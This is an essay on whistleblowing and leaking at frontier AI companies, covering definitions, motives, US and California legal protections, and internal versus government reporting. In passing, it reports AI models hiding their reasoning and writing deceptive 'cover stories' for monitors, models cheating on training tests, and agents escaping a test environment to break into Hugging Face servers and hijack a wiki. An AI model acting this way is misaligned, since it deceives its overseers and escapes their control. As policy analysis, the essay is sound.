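# Whistleblowing and leaking inside companies that build powerful AI

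## Whistleblowing, leaking and the information at stake

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. A leaker releases confidential information to an outsider without authorisation, whatever the information or the motive. Much of the writing on whistleblowing and leaking concerns governments. In 2026 both became regular sources of public knowledge about frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples.

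In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use "frontier" for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. They also name areas where the public lacks information about such models: how companies acquire their data, what they do for safety and security, how they test a model before release, and what happens after release.

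### What staff know and outsiders do not

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff see such test results first, and few outsiders would have known enough to ask about them.

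Staff also learn of incidents early. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). But when its agents hijacked a German wiki site, OpenAI reportedly knew for months and kept quiet until independent researchers exposed the hijacking (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). Even invited outsiders see rather little. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, for six days, and critics complained about the limits on METR's time and access.

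Training methods are a third kind of inside knowledge, the kind competitors would most like to have, and they also matter for safety. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at collecting the reward by cheating. Someone who works on training knows which tests the company uses and how often the model cheats on them.

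The information at stake also includes release plans and disagreements over them. Mills's sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and another over whether to train new ones at all. Some employees thought that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. This information is less concrete than a test result, because it concerns people's judgement and an outsider cannot verify it. It may still be valuable, since a legislator would probably want to know if the people who know a model best are split over whether to release it.

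### What counts as whistleblowing

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies "that may be able to effect action". Researchers use this definition most often.

Under this definition, a person can blow the whistle after leaving the company. The person must lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels an unsafe release is not a whistleblower. The whistleblower may be named or anonymous. Reporting may be part of the person's job, as it is for an internal auditor, although Near and Miceli note that such people can come under unofficial pressure to stay silent. Safety researchers at an AI company are often in this position, since the company pays them to find failures.

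In 1985, scholars disagreed about whether a complaint had to go to someone outside the organisation to count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included internal complaints because a worker who goes around the chain of command challenges the organisation's authority in either case, and because nobody had yet compared the two kinds to see how much they differ. Under their definition, reports to a company hotline, the board or a regulator are all whistleblowing.

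The word "illegitimate" is the hardest to apply. Near and Miceli take the concept from the sociologist Max Weber. An act is legitimate if the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once required employees to buy their products, and the practice lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it. Someone who merely dislikes a legitimate decision and suggests a better one is a different kind of dissenter from a whistleblower. If a company trains a model that some of its staff think could escape human control, it may well be breaking no law, but the staff and the executives disagree about whether it has the authority to run that risk.

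Kumar and Santoro's definition in *A Justification of Whistleblowing* gets around this by including misconduct that poses an "immediate or even potential danger to the public interest". Including danger as well as wrongdoing covers most of the disputes at AI companies, but it also brings in disputes about judgement, because two competent researchers can disagree about whether a test result shows a danger.

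Writers disagree about whether a whistleblower must be right. In *Whistle-blower or leaker?*, a memo to Associated Press staff about Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, Kent says a whistleblower must expose wrongdoing, not simply assert it, so while the wrongdoing is in dispute a reporter should write "leaker" or describe what the person did. Near and Miceli place illegitimacy "in the eye of the beholder". Kent's rule is sensible for a news agency that wants to avoid taking sides, but it works poorly for AI, where nobody may ever establish whether an unreleased model would have caused a disaster. It seems better to classify a disclosure by what the insider believed and to treat its accuracy as a separate question.

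### Why people leak

The best-known list of motives for leaking comes from Stephen Hess, a scholar of government at the Brookings Institution. Hess (2017), in *On administration leaks*, traces it to a book he published in 1984. Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?* reprints a later version, with six types:

- the ego leak, which makes the source feel important;
- the goodwill leak, which earns credit with a reporter for later use;
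- the policy leak, which argues for or against a proposal and uses inside information to get attention;
- the animus leak, which settles a grudge by embarrassing someone;
- the trial-balloon leak, which reveals a plan still under discussion, usually (Hess thinks) because the source wants to see it shot down;
- the whistle-blower leak, a last resort for career staff who feel that they cannot correct a wrong through regular channels.

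Hess believes that ego is the most frequent motive for leaking, though perhaps not the motive behind the major leaks. He classes the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that reached the press in 1971, as a policy leak. He also warns that motives mix, because people with a grudge against each other tend to disagree about policy as well.

The list draws on one observer's long experience of Washington, so it is more useful for naming kinds of leaks than for measuring them. Hess himself found it inadequate in 2017, when he described the leaks of the early Trump administration as almost a war between the civil service and a president it thought dangerous. That description fits some of the 2026 disclosures from AI companies better than any of his six types do. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which sounds like both a policy leak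 and a whistle-blower leak. But the sources are unnamed, and grudges or ego may have been among their motives.

Leaks can come from the top of a company as well as the lower ranks. Santa Clara University's *the ethics of leaks* discusses whether George Keyworth, a longtime Hewlett-Packard board member, violated his fiduciary duty, a director's legal obligation to act in the company's interest, by talking to reporters about company business. Martin (2015), in *Strategy for public interest leaking*, thinks that most leaking by politicians and officials serves private interests or political goals, and that public interest leaks usually come from lower-level employees.

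### Telling the two apart, and where they overlap

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the company. A leak is the disclosure of any confidential information to an outsider, including details such as the colour of a new logo.

A leak also has to be unauthorised. Whistleblowing can be authorised or unauthorised, and a company that sets up a hotline has authorised employees to use it. In practice, authorisation comes in degrees. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of secrecy in the US government, distinguishes true leaks from "plants", which officials have approved, and introduces the word "pleaks" for the large grey area between them. At a frontier AI company, a plant might be an executive letting a reporter know about impressive results a week before a launch.

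Anonymity and motive are weaker guides. According to Veeneman's *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing*, the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers, describes a leaker as an anonymous source of unauthorised information. It describes a whistleblower as a worker who reveals serious wrongdoing, mismanagement, waste or other abuse of public trust. The first definition depends on how a person discloses information and the second on what they disclose, so the same person can be both. A grudge doesn't make a danger less real, either. An engineer who hates the head of research and sends a regulator proof of a falsified safety test is still a whistleblower.

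The classic example of someone who was both a whistleblower and a leaker is "Deep Throat", the secret source who helped the *Washington Post* report the Watergate scandal in the 1970s. He was Mark Felt, the second-in-command at the FBI. Near and Miceli cite him as an anonymous whistleblower, and by any ordinary standard he was also leaking. Martin calls the combination "anonymous whistleblowing" or "public interest leaking". He mentions a group of Australian government employees who worried about fraud in the national health insurance system, expected their superiors to do nothing, and regularly passed information to the media to force action.

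People argue over "whistleblower" and "leaker" because the choice of word affects how others judge the act. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, whom Veeneman quotes, considers "leaker" a pejorative that takes away a whistleblower's moral high ground. Some experimental evidence supports this. In the first of three studies in *Judging the actions of "whistle-blowers" versus "leakers"*, participants read a scenario that cast them as someone exposing misconduct in their own group. Those labelled a "whistle-blower" rated their actions as more moral, and themselves as more likely to speak up, than those labelled a "leaker". The participants were rating an imagined situation, so the results are weak evidence of what staff with a job to lose would do.

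The following invented cases show how the definitions work.

| Case | Whistleblowing? | Leaking? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher sends a regulator evidence that the company misreported a safety test | Yes | No, if the law permits the report | The regulator can act, and the researcher does not need the company's permission |
| A designer tells a reporter the features and launch date of an unannounced product | No | Yes | The plan is confidential but shows no wrongdoing or danger |
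| An engineer passes an alarming test result to an outside evaluator | Depends | Depends | If the company's agreement with the evaluator covers the result, this is ordinary work; if not, it is probably both |
| A safety researcher tells a board member that managers skipped a promised test | Yes | No | The board can act, and nothing has left the company |
| An employee anonymously gives a reporter the record of a dangerous incident that the company concealed | Yes | Yes | The content is a danger and the release is unauthorised |
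| A departing scientist publishes an essay calling the company reckless, with no inside details | Borderline | No | The essay reveals no confidential information, and perhaps no specific practice either |

The answer changes most easily in the evaluator case. Even with the same file and the same people, it would depend on the wording of an agreement that hardly anyone has read. Something like this seems to have led to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

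The first case depends on statutes that protect only some reports. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says existing law generally protects whistleblowers in California when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone within the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press.

### Classified and unclassified information

Classified information is information a government has formally made secret. Pozen explains that in the United States, the Espionage Act of 1917 and other statutes make it a crime to gather, receive or pass on information about national defence in a broad range of circumstances. But prosecutions are rare. Pozen counted roughly a dozen over leaks to the media in the Act's first 96 years, eight of them under the Obama administration. Courts have given a great deal of protection to journalists who publish leaks but very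 little to the leakers themselves.

An insider who finds wrongdoing in classified material can lawfully report it to few places. Veeneman names Congress and an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. Unclassified information may also be restricted. ClearanceJobs' *top 5 cases of whistleblowing gone wrong* (2022) quotes a warning that Defense Department staff and contractors break the law if they give "controlled unclassified information", a US government category, to people without a lawful need for it. An AI company with a defence contract may hold both kinds of material.

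The disputes described so far, however, concern a company's own information, which no government has made secret. Contracts and trade-secret law keep it confidential. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, and an employer can dismiss someone who breaks one, sue for damages, or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. Trade-secret law covers information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. It is enforced mostly through civil suits, although US law also makes some theft of trade secrets a crime.

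Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements do not cover quite the same information. A method for training a model is an obvious trade secret. The record of an embarrassing incident is a less natural one, because the company wants to hide it mainly to protect its reputation rather than to keep an advantage over rivals. A broadly worded confidentiality agreement covers both. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the proprietary status of many algorithms shields them from scrutiny. Katyal describes Christopher Wylie as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements. Wylie revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from some 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed.

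Company information also differs from classified information in that the company, rather than an official, decides what is secret, even though the company is a party to any dispute over its own safety record.

### Damaging and hazardous information

Companies, reporters and staff all speak of "harmful" disclosures, but the word can refer to two kinds of information. Damaging information hurts the company's reputation, business or legal position, while hazardous information could help someone harm the public.

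OpenAI's months of silence about the German wiki site damaged the company once they became known, but it is hard to see how knowing about them would help an attacker. The same is true of most of what Mills's sources described. The reverse would be true if a company's model discovered a flaw in software that hospitals use. The discovery might reflect well on the company, but publishing the details before anyone had repaired the flaw would be dangerous. Leaking model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is both dangerous and damaging to the company, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company loses its most valuable product.

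A single document can also be both damaging and hazardous. Suppose an incident report describes how an agent exploited a weakness to break out of its test environment, and records that a manager had ignored two warnings about that weakness. The ignored warnings are damaging, and the description of the weakness is hazardous for as long as other systems share it. An insider could often remove just the technical passage, but this takes skill to do well, and outsiders then have less evidence for checking the claim. Details about infrastructure are harder to classify. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the material behind the October dismissals concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details might help an intruder or might be harmless, and too little about them is public to tell.

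The public has its own interest in keeping hazardous information secret. Secrecy mainly serves the company when information is only damaging to it, and the public may be better off knowing. A company has an incentive to describe damaging information as hazardous.

### How a dispute becomes public

The quietest route is to report to an authority, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislator's office. The public may hear nothing unless the authority opens a case or publishes its findings. Authorities can also demand documents on their own initiative. Around the start of October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks.

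A press leak is faster and can protect the source's identity. The reporter combines several accounts and asks the company for comment, as Mills did. Readers have to trust the reporter because they cannot judge how much any one source knew.

People who publicly announce their resignations do so under their own names. On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic over the risk that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw the posts. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, used an essay in *The Atlantic* to argue that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Constantin (2026) reported his departure in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style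 safeguards*. Someone who has left can speak more freely but, as Martin points out, loses access to new information.

An open letter lets several people share the risk of speaking out. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI addressed theirs to the company's safety oversight groups and posted it publicly. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

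Testimony lets lawmakers question the insider, and when the hearing is public, it is both an external channel and a public disclosure. Coxon also testified, less than a month after resigning, and told the New York City Council that "companies are being extremely reckless given the stakes", as the Jamaica Observer reported in *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

Filing a lawsuit in the United States immediately makes a dispute public, because anyone can normally read the complaint. An employee might sue over a dismissal, or a customer or a state over an injury. Each side can later require the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and whatever the parties file as evidence usually becomes public unless the judge seals it. This route is slow and expensive, but it can reveal emails and test records that no insider chose to release.

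## The case for keeping disputes inside the company

One view is that an employee who finds a danger should take it to a manager, a compliance team or the board, and that the company should then decide what outsiders learn. In the strongest form of this view, the company may tell a regulator, bring in an outside evaluator or publish a report, but an individual employee should not make that choice alone.

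The case comes partly from AI companies and partly from security specialists. The specialists mostly write about spies and thieves, so their advice does not automatically apply to whistleblowers.

### Trust

Safety researchers have to write things that would look terrible in a newspaper. Someone reviewing a new model might list ten ways it could cause a disaster, nine of which turn out to be impossible, or argue in a draft that a colleague's test is worthless. If staff expect such documents to leak, they may soften them or move the discussion to phone calls, and managers may show the documents to fewer people. The company then misses problems that a frank discussion would have caught, and later investigators have less of a written record.

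OpenAI cited trust when it dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work". In a later post quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The dismissed researchers agree with OpenAI that candid work needs trust. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni doubted that anyone could safely reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) unless those closest to the risks could work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with each other and with third parties. They feared that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI thinks that mishandling information destroys trust,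 while the researchers think that sudden punishment under unclear rules does. Both could be right, in which case the need for trust is a better argument for clear rules on sharing information than for strict ones.

### Partial knowledge

An employee who sees an alarming test result may not know that another team has repeated the test and found a mistake in it, or that executives have already cancelled the release. This can happen in any large organisation, and good security makes it more likely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes how a company could protect its training techniques and design know-how. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and computer systems so that fewer people have "complete knowledge" of a technique. Higher levels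 of security require stricter compartments. It seems to follow that the better a company guards its secrets, the less able any one employee is to judge the whole situation.

The risk of a mistaken disclosure also grows with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose that 20 employees know about a test result, that disclosing it would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A rule that nobody acts without consulting the others would remove much of the risk.

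The example is crude, because colleagues talk to each other and tend to make the same mistakes. The same arithmetic also applies when the company is hiding a real danger. If each of the 20 has only a 5% chance of speaking out, the public still has a 64% chance of hearing about it. Whether colleagues should have a veto therefore depends on whether wrongful disclosure or wrongful silence would be worse.

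The objection that an employee knows only some of the facts is stronger against going to the press than against telling a board member or regulator, who, unlike a newspaper reader, can ask for the missing documents. The objection is also somewhat circular when the company decides who sees what and then complains that its critics haven't seen enough.

### Irreversibility

A company can correct a false accusation, though perhaps not quickly or completely, but nobody can recall model weights or an attack method once strangers have copied them.

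In 2024 a team at RAND called model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, because a thief could use them to abuse the model almost without restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, adds that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage the developer to be careful. But as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, so this part of the argument rests on what a theft could do.

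Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But the technique may improve several generations of models, and it may also be very easy to pass on. Participants in the RAND team's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

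Some techniques give a company only a few weeks' lead, so leaking them does less lasting damage. Even a lasting loss to the company may not harm the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread.

### Guidance on insider threats

Advice on protecting weights has long treated staff as a risk. The 2024 RAND report prioritized reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) places insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of weights and other intellectual property. It warns that one insider, acting for money, for a foreign government or out of ideology, could copy years of research in minutes. It describes ordinary commercial background checks as insufficient and suggests that security clearances or something like them could help companies divide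 up sensitive work.

Besides theft, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers employees who might use a powerful internal model for a large cyberattack or to develop a biological weapon. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, recommends programmes to detect insider threats.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put such programmes at level three of their five security levels, along with formal classification of data and the separation of networks. Level three is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, including "disgruntled employees". According to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies' security is already roughly at RAND's level three, which would not stop attackers with greater resources. Levels four and five could involve government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel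 and communication, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn would probably change how a company works.

These recommendations rely heavily on expert judgement. For example, the 20 participants in the RAND workshop rated bribery, extortion, careless talk and other human routes as the most serious threat. Their ratings help show where a company is exposed, but not how often its staff leak.

The RAND team defines a threat to include any insider with legitimate access who passes a technique to an unauthorised person, whatever the motive. An engineer who gives the technique to a reporter is classed with one who sells it to a rival. This is reasonable for a security team, which can see that a file has left the company but not why. But monitoring intended for spies may also catch someone collecting evidence for a regulator. The definition covers techniques and know-how, though, so it gives a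 company no reason to treat the record of a broken promise the same way.

### Accountability

Whoever decides what to share, and with whom, should have to answer for the decision. An executive who decides badly can lose their job or end up in court, while an anonymous leaker may never have to explain anything. The executive also has options that an employee usually lacks, such as warning the affected firms in confidence and telling the public only after they have fixed the problem.

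Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list what companies should consider when deciding whether to share a technique: whether it could enable harm, how likely others are to discover it independently, the state of competition, and the pace and direction of AI development. They take no position on which techniques companies should share. Few employees would know enough about all of these factors. But because the list includes competition, the person weighing the public's safety is also weighing the company's commercial position.

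### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The best recent example for this view comes from cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published details of both.

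More serious discoveries came from tests of models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. Working separately, each company's researchers discovered flaws in cryptographic algorithms that internet security depends on. Both companies went to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

On December 2, three US agencies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those responsible for the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption.

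In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some cryptographic algorithms (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses had always existed but did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

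If an employee had posted the method online in November, attackers could have started work while nearly everyone still relied on the affected systems. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses need months to move off them, and a hospital or a small bank might need longer. Depending on the algorithms involved, attackers might also have been able to read old messages they had stored. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public suggests some limit to the harm, but that assurance may depend partly on the method staying secret. Even if the employee had only named an algorithm, other researchers would have known where to look.

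All four arguments apply here. Researchers needed to discuss the findings freely, few of them could have known how quickly the rest of the world could respond, publication would have been permanent, and somebody had to decide in what order to tell people. It is also an easy case. The discovery was plainly hazardous, and the companies had little selfish reason to hide it because it made them look capable rather than negligent.

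Even so, the partial disclosure caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to reassure businesses that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, while still advising them to adopt the new algorithms quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the experts who could explain the situation were staying quiet. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for it instead of the NSA. This would be a middle course between publishing the method and telling the public almost nothing.

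Going to the government first also gave officials influence over what happened next. In an update on December 7, Soghoian cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the companies shut down their AI cryptography research. The companies had argued in their statement that other laboratories could make similar discoveries and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. If they are right, secrecy allows time for repairs but cannot protect the old systems indefinitely.

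### How far the arguments reach

The argument that leaks are irreversible applies only to hazardous information, at least as an argument about the public good. News that a manager ignored two safety warnings is as permanent as a leaked attack method, but it is damaging rather than hazardous. Most guidance on insider threats is similarly narrow, covering weights, techniques and the misuse of models. Some of those techniques are dangerous in the wrong hands, but others are only valuable to a rival.

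The argument from trust applies mostly to damaging information, because drafts and internal disagreements are usually more embarrassing than dangerous. Partial knowledge is a problem for both damaging and hazardous information, since an employee may accuse a colleague unfairly or wrongly think that a technical detail is harmless. The argument from accountability also applies to both, but is much stronger for hazardous information. A company generally shares the public's interest in keeping a new attack method from criminals, but the person who decides whether to release damaging information may be the person it would embarrass.

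### The company as its own judge

This conflict of interest is the main objection to keeping disputes inside the company. OpenAI reportedly said nothing for months about the hijacked German wiki site, which shows how the conflict can work in practice.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for doubt in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND report. They note that competitive pressure and inconsistent practice raise questions about whether self-regulation is adequate. They also studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the founders of those systems did not believe market forces would produce adequate safeguards. The report is about protection against theft and misuse, which companies have a commercial reason to want. If competition can lead a company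 to neglect even that, it seems unlikely to make the company eager to publicise its own failures.

Defenders of internal handling can reply that the executives do not have to judge themselves. A board can overrule them, an auditor can check their records, and an outside evaluator can examine a model or an incident under a confidentiality agreement that keeps hazardous details secret. For example, METR published a detailed report on its work on the Hugging Face break-in in late August 2026, so the public learned a good deal without a leak.

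The reply depends on how much access and independence the people doing the checking have. A company that chooses its evaluator can limit the evaluator's time, narrow the questions or end the arrangement. Forlini reports that the dismissed OpenAI researchers worried the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. A board has more formal power than an evaluator, but it still has to learn of a problem, often from the managers it is supposed to supervise.

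Mitch and colleagues compare self-regulation with three stricter systems and expect self-regulation to achieve the least security. All three stricter systems include audits and incident reporting. They expect the most security from the system in which the government enforces standards by law. That system also gives whistleblowers a way to report violations and legal protection when they do.

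## The case for legally protected reports to government

A different view is that employees should be able to report concerns to a government authority without the company punishing them. The authority can investigate without publishing what it learns, so employees do not have to choose between trusting the company and telling the public.

In the United States, the main advocates of this view are the sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025; the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI); and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at frontier AI companies.

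### Why tell an authority

The sponsors want to protect reports to government mainly because they think officials know too little about AI's risks. Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried in a statement that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Chuck Grassley, the Republican who leads the effort, said in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that too many people in AI feel "unable to speak up when they see something wrong".

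Governments can also learn about risks from audits, tests before release and incident reports. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory, and they saw little chance that it soon would. They expected insiders to matter even if it did, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, still relies on insiders' tips despite its extensive powers.

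Reporting to an authority also avoids some of the problems with leaks. An official can ask for records that the employee has not seen, and can sometimes compel the company to produce them. Hazardous details reach a few officials instead of the public, which lowers the risk, although those officials could still mishandle them.

Laws that protect whistleblowers place little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold stress that a company can comply simply by not retaliating, without having to delay a release or adopt any particular safety practice. They think this may explain why some people who usually oppose AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado, reacted favourably to a Californian whistleblower bill. But legal protection could encourage mistaken or false reports, which would take up officials' time.

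### Dangerous but lawful

The main problem with this view is that most whistleblower law for private employees protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI staff is legal.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds in a routine test that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A creative prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits after a disaster, but before one, nobody could be sure that the company had broken the law, so an employee who warned an agency could not be sure of protection. Law often lags behind technology. The file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, and American courts were still settling the legality of similar services in 2005.

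This invented case is useful for comparing laws. An engineer at a frontier AI company learns that the company will test a new model's hacking skills next week. She believes a flaw in the test environment could let the model's agents escape onto the internet. No law forbids the test. Her manager thinks she is wrong about the flaw, so she describes it in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her.

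*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that if an employee had seen the risk of the Hugging Face break-in beforehand and told the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

### California

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so its law matters most. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. The section protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. They may report it to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section applies even if reporting problems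 is part of the employee's job, which helps safety researchers. It also forbids company policies that prevent such reports.

If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, California courts presume the report was the reason, and the employer has to rebut this. But section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's rules for keeping trade secrets confidential, or to action against employees who break those rules.

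In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law specifically for frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. It protects some reports of danger even when the company has broken no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

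- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI, criticising an early draft, gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective advice on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The example also applies to the final law, because conventional explosives are not on the list.

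SB 53's whistleblower protection also covers few people. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the final version leaves out contractors. A software engineer on another team who finds evidence of such a risk may have no protection under it.

SB 53 may have a wider indirect effect. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore be illegal in California, and any employee in the state can report illegal conduct under section 1102.5. This closes part of the gap, since an insider who sees the company ignore its own framework no longer has to prove that anyone is in danger.

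The law also requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These companies must give the person who reported a concern an update at least once a month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

### Other American law

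New York and Illinois protect reports of danger more broadly. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice that the employee reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. The employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI found a similar test in Illinois, where a good-faith belief in the danger is enough. Neither law is limited to AI companies or has a threshold of 50 casualties. However, most of the relevant staff work in California, which limits the laws' usefulness.

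Where no statute applies, an employee may still have a claim under common law, which judges develop case by case. Courts typically bar employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy. The outcomes of these claims are hard to predict, so they offer little reassurance to someone deciding whether to report.

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for railway workers, food workers and others. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover staff of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. A report about an AI danger would be covered only if it also involved such a violation, for example if the company had misled its shareholders about the danger.

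Staff of federal contractors may have better protection than AI employees generally realise. 41 U.S.C. 4712 and a similar law for defence contractors protect them when they report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and the wording does not require the danger to be illegal. They can report to members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and the federal employee who oversees the contract, among others. Many AI companies sell to the government, so some of their staff could use these laws, though a court might require the danger to be connected to the contract.

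Congress has been trying to strengthen these protections. On May 21, the Senate passed a bill that covers retaliation ordered by a federal employee (Congressional Record, 2026). The House unanimously passed its own version on July 20 (National Whistleblower Center, 2026). According to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, the two chambers still had to settle their differences, and the House version leaves out intelligence contractors.

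### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

An employee who keeps their job may still face a lawsuit, because a description of a test environment could be a trade secret.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the disclosure is "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. An employee who reports such a danger may have no protection against dismissal or a trade-secret claim.

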